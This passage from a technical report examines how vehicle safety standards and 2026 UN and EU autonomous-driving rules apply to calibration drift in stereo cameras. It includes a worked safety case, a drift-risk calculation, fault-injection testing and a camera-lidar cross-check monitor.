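The choice of standard also affects how strict the requirement is. For random hardware failures, the target suggested in ISO 26262 is less than one dangerous failure per 100 million hours for the most safety-critical functions. There is no such target for systematic faults. Under ISO 21448, the manufacturer sets and justifies its own acceptance criterion. Possenti and colleagues class worn sensor parts as random hardware failures and firmware crashes as systematic faults, but they put calibration faults in neither group. A very strict numerical target could therefore apply to a slipping bracket, or none at all. A manufacturer can avoid this uncertainty by analysing drift under both standards and giving the teams responsible for each analysis the same limit in degrees.

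### Standards for machine learning and safety cases

ISO/PAS 8800, a 2024 specification for machine learning in road vehicles, covers a learned component from its requirements and training data to its use on the road. It also covers the argument that the component's remaining errors are acceptable. To apply it to the example rig, the manufacturer could require test data with the cameras turned as far as the safety case allows. The manufacturer should also record whether the network was trained on misaligned images, because this training can make drift harder to notice.

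UL 4600, a US standard for autonomous products, describes what a safety case should address and how to assess it, but does not set a minimum level of driving performance. Manufacturers also have to track safety performance indicators, which are measurements that can show whether the safety case still holds. A useful indicator for drift would be the share of cars whose cameras are out of tolerance at a service. If the safety case assumes one harmful drift per 100,000 hours and technicians find ten times as many, it has failed, even if no car has crashed.

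### Binding rules in late 2026

UN Regulation 157 has been in force since 2021 and covers cars that keep their lane on motorways without constant driver supervision. The system must check itself for failures and confirm its performance at all times. As an example, the regulation suggests checking that the system has detected an object at least as far away as its declared range since the car started. For speeds up to 60 km/h, that range must be at least 46 m.

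Drift could cause a stereo camera to pass this check. With 0.1 degrees of inward yaw, the example rig measures an object 40 m away as being at about 46 m, so the software could conclude that it has confirmed the camera's range. The regulation also requires the manufacturer to provide evidence that wear and ageing will not reduce the sensors' performance below the required minimum during the vehicle's life. This requirement is more useful against drift because a slowly loosening bracket is a form of wear, so the evidence should include how far cameras turn over the years.

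WP.29, the UN forum for vehicle regulations, adopted new rules for fully autonomous vehicles on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). The rules consist of UN Regulation 185, for countries that recognise each other's vehicle approvals, and Global Technical Regulation No. 26, which countries write into their own law.

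Regulation 185 was not yet in force in late 2026. The United Nations (2026) sent the draft to the participating countries on 30 July, and it counts as adopted unless more than one-fifth of them object within six months, so it could not enter into force before the end of January 2027. Canada must pass its own regulation before the rules become enforceable there, according to the law firm Bennett Jones' summary, *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). In January 2026, the US representative said the United States intended to publish the draft technical regulation for public comment.

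According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), a page on a website that tracks vehicle rules, the technical regulation requires manufacturers to have a safety management system and a safety case, to test in simulation, on a track and on the road, and to continue monitoring after sale. The page also reports that the Japanese co-chair of the drafting group told WP.29 that both drafts rely more on these measures than on strict pass/fail tests. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) likewise describes a safety-case approach instead of a single performance threshold. A manufacturer should therefore expect to propose and defend its own drift limit.

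According to Bennett Jones, the system must be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver, and it cannot rely on software that modifies itself by learning in real time. The second requirement could affect online calibration. A network that retrained itself on the road would clearly be a problem, but software that re-estimates a camera's angle by a fixed method is probably acceptable, because it changes a stored number and not the network. A manufacturer would still be wise to agree this with the approval authority early, because its method for handling drift may depend on it.

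A guidance document that GlobalAutoRegs (2026) lists for the WP.29 session of 16 to 20 November 2026 covers how the system should perform in nominal, critical and failure situations. Undetected calibration drift is hard to classify in these terms because the vehicle has a fault, but its software behaves as if the situation were nominal. Tests of failure situations should therefore include faults that testers do not report to the vehicle's software.

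In the EU, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) sets the procedures and technical specifications for approving the driving systems of fully automated vehicles. The consolidated version current in late 2026 is dated 24 March 2026. Type approval applies to a design, so maintenance or in-service monitoring has to detect a camera that shifts two years after delivery.

The United States has no type approval, so manufacturers certify their own vehicles. They must notify NHTSA within five working days of determining that a safety defect exists. Tesla filed its camera recall report a week after deciding on the recall. Because the deadline starts only once the manufacturer has identified a defect, it does little to reveal drift that the manufacturer isn't measuring.

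### A safety case for the example rig

A short safety case for the example rig can start from the braking contract. The vehicle drives at up to 20 m/s, needs 43 m to stop, and brakes when a stationary obstacle appears to be 50 m away or closer. The case covers only yaw between the two cameras and assumes the vehicle has a forward lidar, which the monitor uses as a reference.

| Step | Claim | Evidence |
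|---|---|---|
| Tolerated depth error | An obstacle at 43 m never appears farther away than 50 m | Braking tests on wet and dry roads, with light and heavy loads |
| Harmful drift | The error stays within this limit for up to 0.065° of inward yaw, if matching errors are at most 0.5 pixels | Stereo geometry, and recorded drives with one camera's images turned |
| Monitor | An alarm goes off at 0.04° | Injected yaw in recordings, and cameras turned by hand |
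| Response | The vehicle slows to 10 m/s and requests service | Track tests with a turned camera |
| Remaining risk | Undetected harmful drift is present for no more than about 0.05% of driving time | Drift measurements from the fleet, the monitor's miss rate and service records |

The monitor compares each object's measured disparity with the disparity expected from its lidar distance. A yaw of 0.04 degrees shifts the disparity by 0.7 pixels. If a single comparison has a random error of about 0.25 pixels, the average of 100 independent comparisons has an error of about 0.025 pixels, equivalent to 0.0014 degrees. Real errors will be larger because some don't average out, but 0.0014 degrees is far enough below 0.04 degrees to leave a margin for them. Lidar is a suitable reference because a slight turn of the lidar barely changes the distance it measures.

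At 10 m/s, the vehicle needs only 13.3 m to stop. If it brakes when an obstacle appears to be 15 m away, the disparity can be wrong by up to 4.2 pixels and the vehicle will still stop in time. Subtracting 0.5 pixels for matching errors leaves room for an inward yaw of about 0.21 degrees, more than three times the limit at 20 m/s.

The gap between the alarm at 0.04 degrees and the limit at 0.065 degrees gives the vehicle time to respond to gradual drift. It doesn't help if a knock turns a camera by 0.3 degrees at once. That exceeds even the limit for driving at 10 m/s, so the vehicle has to stop as soon as it safely can. The safety case needs a second response for large drift estimates, with its own tests.

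### The share of driving time with undetected drift

The last row of the safety case depends on three assumed numbers. Harmful drift begins once per 100,000 hours of driving, the monitor misses 5% of cases, and each missed case lasts 1,000 hours until a technician corrects it at a service. The share of driving time with undetected drift is

(1 / 100,000) × 0.05 × 1,000 = 0.0005, or 0.05%

In 10 million hours of driving, 100 harmful drifts begin. The monitor misses five, and the affected cars drive a total of 5,000 hours with them. For a car driven 500 hours a year, this averages 15 minutes of undetected drift a year, but most cars never have any, while an affected car drives with it for two years.

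Some details change the result by less than the uncertainty in the inputs. If drift begins at a random time between services 1,000 hours apart, a missed case lasts 500 hours on average, which halves the result. If the monitor takes an hour to detect the other 95% of cases, those cases add only about 0.001% of driving time.

The 5% also has to mean the share of harmful drifts that the monitor fails to detect before service. A monitor that misses 5% of drifts in one check may detect most of them in the next. The drifts it still misses are mainly those it cannot detect at all, or those in cars that rarely meet the conditions it needs.

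The table changes one input at a time. The ranges are illustrative.

| Input | Assumed value | Range | Driving time with undetected drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of harmful drift | Once per 100,000 hours | Once per 1,000,000 to once per 10,000 hours | 0.005% to 0.5% |
| Share missed by the monitor | 5% | 1% to 20% | 0.01% to 0.2% |
| Time until service | 1,000 hours | 500 to 2,000 hours | 0.025% to 0.1% |

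The least known input is how often harmful drift begins. Engineers can measure the miss rate by turning cameras, and the manufacturer can choose the service interval, but there are no reliable public figures for how often cameras drift in cars. Ceccarelli and Secci similarly gave no risk ratings for the failures they listed, because they had no reference data to support credible ones.

A manufacturer could collect the data by driving, for example, 600 cars for 500 hours each. If the fleet had no harmful drifts in those 300,000 hours, the manufacturer could be 95% confident that the rate is below one per 100,000 hours. But if the true rate were exactly one per 100,000 hours, the fleet would have three harmful drifts on average, and the test would almost certainly fail to show that the rate is lower. Besides the monitor under test, the cars would also need a reference instrument accurate enough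 to detect a camera rotation of 0.065 degrees.

The same camera and monitor could fail an analysis under ISO 26262 and pass one under ISO 21448. In this example, undetected harmful drift begins once per 2 million hours, which is 50 times the target rate that ISO 26262 suggests for random hardware failures in the most critical functions. Under ISO 21448, the manufacturer could also consider how rarely the error matters. If a vehicle needs its full braking distance once per 10,000 hours, independently of drift, that need coincides with undetected drift about once per 20 million hours.

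### Fault injection

Fault injection means deliberately adding a fault and observing how the system responds. Possenti and colleagues note that fault injection is a common way to show how many faults a safety mechanism detects. They released a toolkit with 94 fault routines: 41 for cameras, 27 for lidar and 26 for radar. The toolkit adds faults to recorded data from Boreas, a public driving dataset.

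Only four of the camera routines concern calibration. Judging from the team's fault list, they cover blur from a drifting focal length, wrong white balance, lens distortion and misalignment between sensors. Faults that vary in severity have four levels, from mild to extreme. The software inserts faults in bursts of consecutive frames, keeps a mounting misalignment the same throughout each burst, and labels every faulty frame.

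These labels would help test the monitor in the safety case. Engineers could add a misalignment to part of a recorded drive, run the monitor, and measure how often and how quickly it raises an alarm. The unchanged frames would show how often it raises false alarms. The published toolkit's routines treat each sensor separately, so for the example rig, engineers would first have to extend it to load stereo recordings and rotate the images from only one camera.

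The results would not directly give the 5% miss rate because Possenti and colleagues did not match the severity levels to measurements of degraded sensors. They describe the results as "sensitivity evidence rather than as quantitative safety figures". A monitor that detects every "severe" misalignment may still miss a turn of 0.065 degrees. Engineers would have to set the angles themselves and confirm some of the results with cameras that have physically turned. This also matters for the new UN rules, which require test environments, including virtual tools, to meet strict credibility criteria (UN News, 2026).

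The toolkit is also untested as a source of evidence about perception. Its creators illustrate one frame per sensor and don't run a detector or monitor on the faulty data. For other camera faults, Ceccarelli and Secci altered KITTI images in 130 configurations and ran six object detectors on them. They also injected faults into a simulated self-driving car, which shows whether a wrong image leads to a wrong action. Repeating their experiments with turned cameras would provide evidence for the second and fourth steps of the safety case.

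### Comparing perception systems on a test vehicle

Evidence can also come from comparing two perception systems while the vehicle drives. In *Connected Dependability Cage*, Aslam, Habib and colleagues (2026) equipped a Volkswagen ID.3 with one network that detects objects in camera images and another that detects them in lidar data. A function monitor compares the two lists of objects, including each object's type, distance and size. If the lists differ by more than limits derived from a hazard analysis, the vehicle makes an emergency stop.

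The monitor compares only objects in a safe zone around the vehicle, which prevents alarms about distant objects that don't matter yet. The zone's size depends on speed, steering angle and braking distance. A second monitor, the anomaly monitor, checks for scenes unlike the training data. In the full design, it would switch the vehicle to a simpler perception system that finds objects in lidar data with fixed geometric rules.

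Aslam and colleagues tested the monitors in two staged scenes in a car park. In the first, they stuck a poster of a car on a box. The camera network reported a truck, the lidar network reported no vehicle, and the test car stopped. In the second, a person lay on the road. The anomaly monitor flagged the unfamiliar posture and the test car stopped. After the team retrained the network on the recorded data, it recognised the person and the monitor no longer raised an alarm. This shows that the network learned that scene, but not that it would recognise other people lying on other roads.

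The team judged the results qualitatively and did not measure miss rates or false alarms. They tested the two monitors separately, but not the switch to the simpler system. Both scenes had unusual objects and correctly calibrated sensors. The comparison depends on calibration because the software has to place the camera and lidar detections in the same coordinates.

The function monitor could in principle detect drift by comparing camera and lidar distances. Suppose the example rig supplied the camera distances and had an inward yaw of 0.1 degrees. For an obstacle at the braking distance for 20 m/s, the camera would measure 51 m and the lidar 43 m. At the braking distance for 10 m/s, the difference would be only about 0.6 m, and at that for walking pace, a few millimetres. The car-park tests were therefore run under conditions in which the monitor would be least likely to detect drift.

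A larger difference would still not show which sensor was wrong. The design calls for a majority of perception systems to confirm each object, but the test vehicle had only two, so there was no majority when they disagreed. Its cameras and lidars also share one rooftop box, so comparing them would not reveal a rotation of the whole box. Possenti and colleagues warn that redundancy in general has a similar limit, because a calibration fault can shift everything a sensor reports while the sensor appears healthy, and giving that sensor less weight does not remove the shift.
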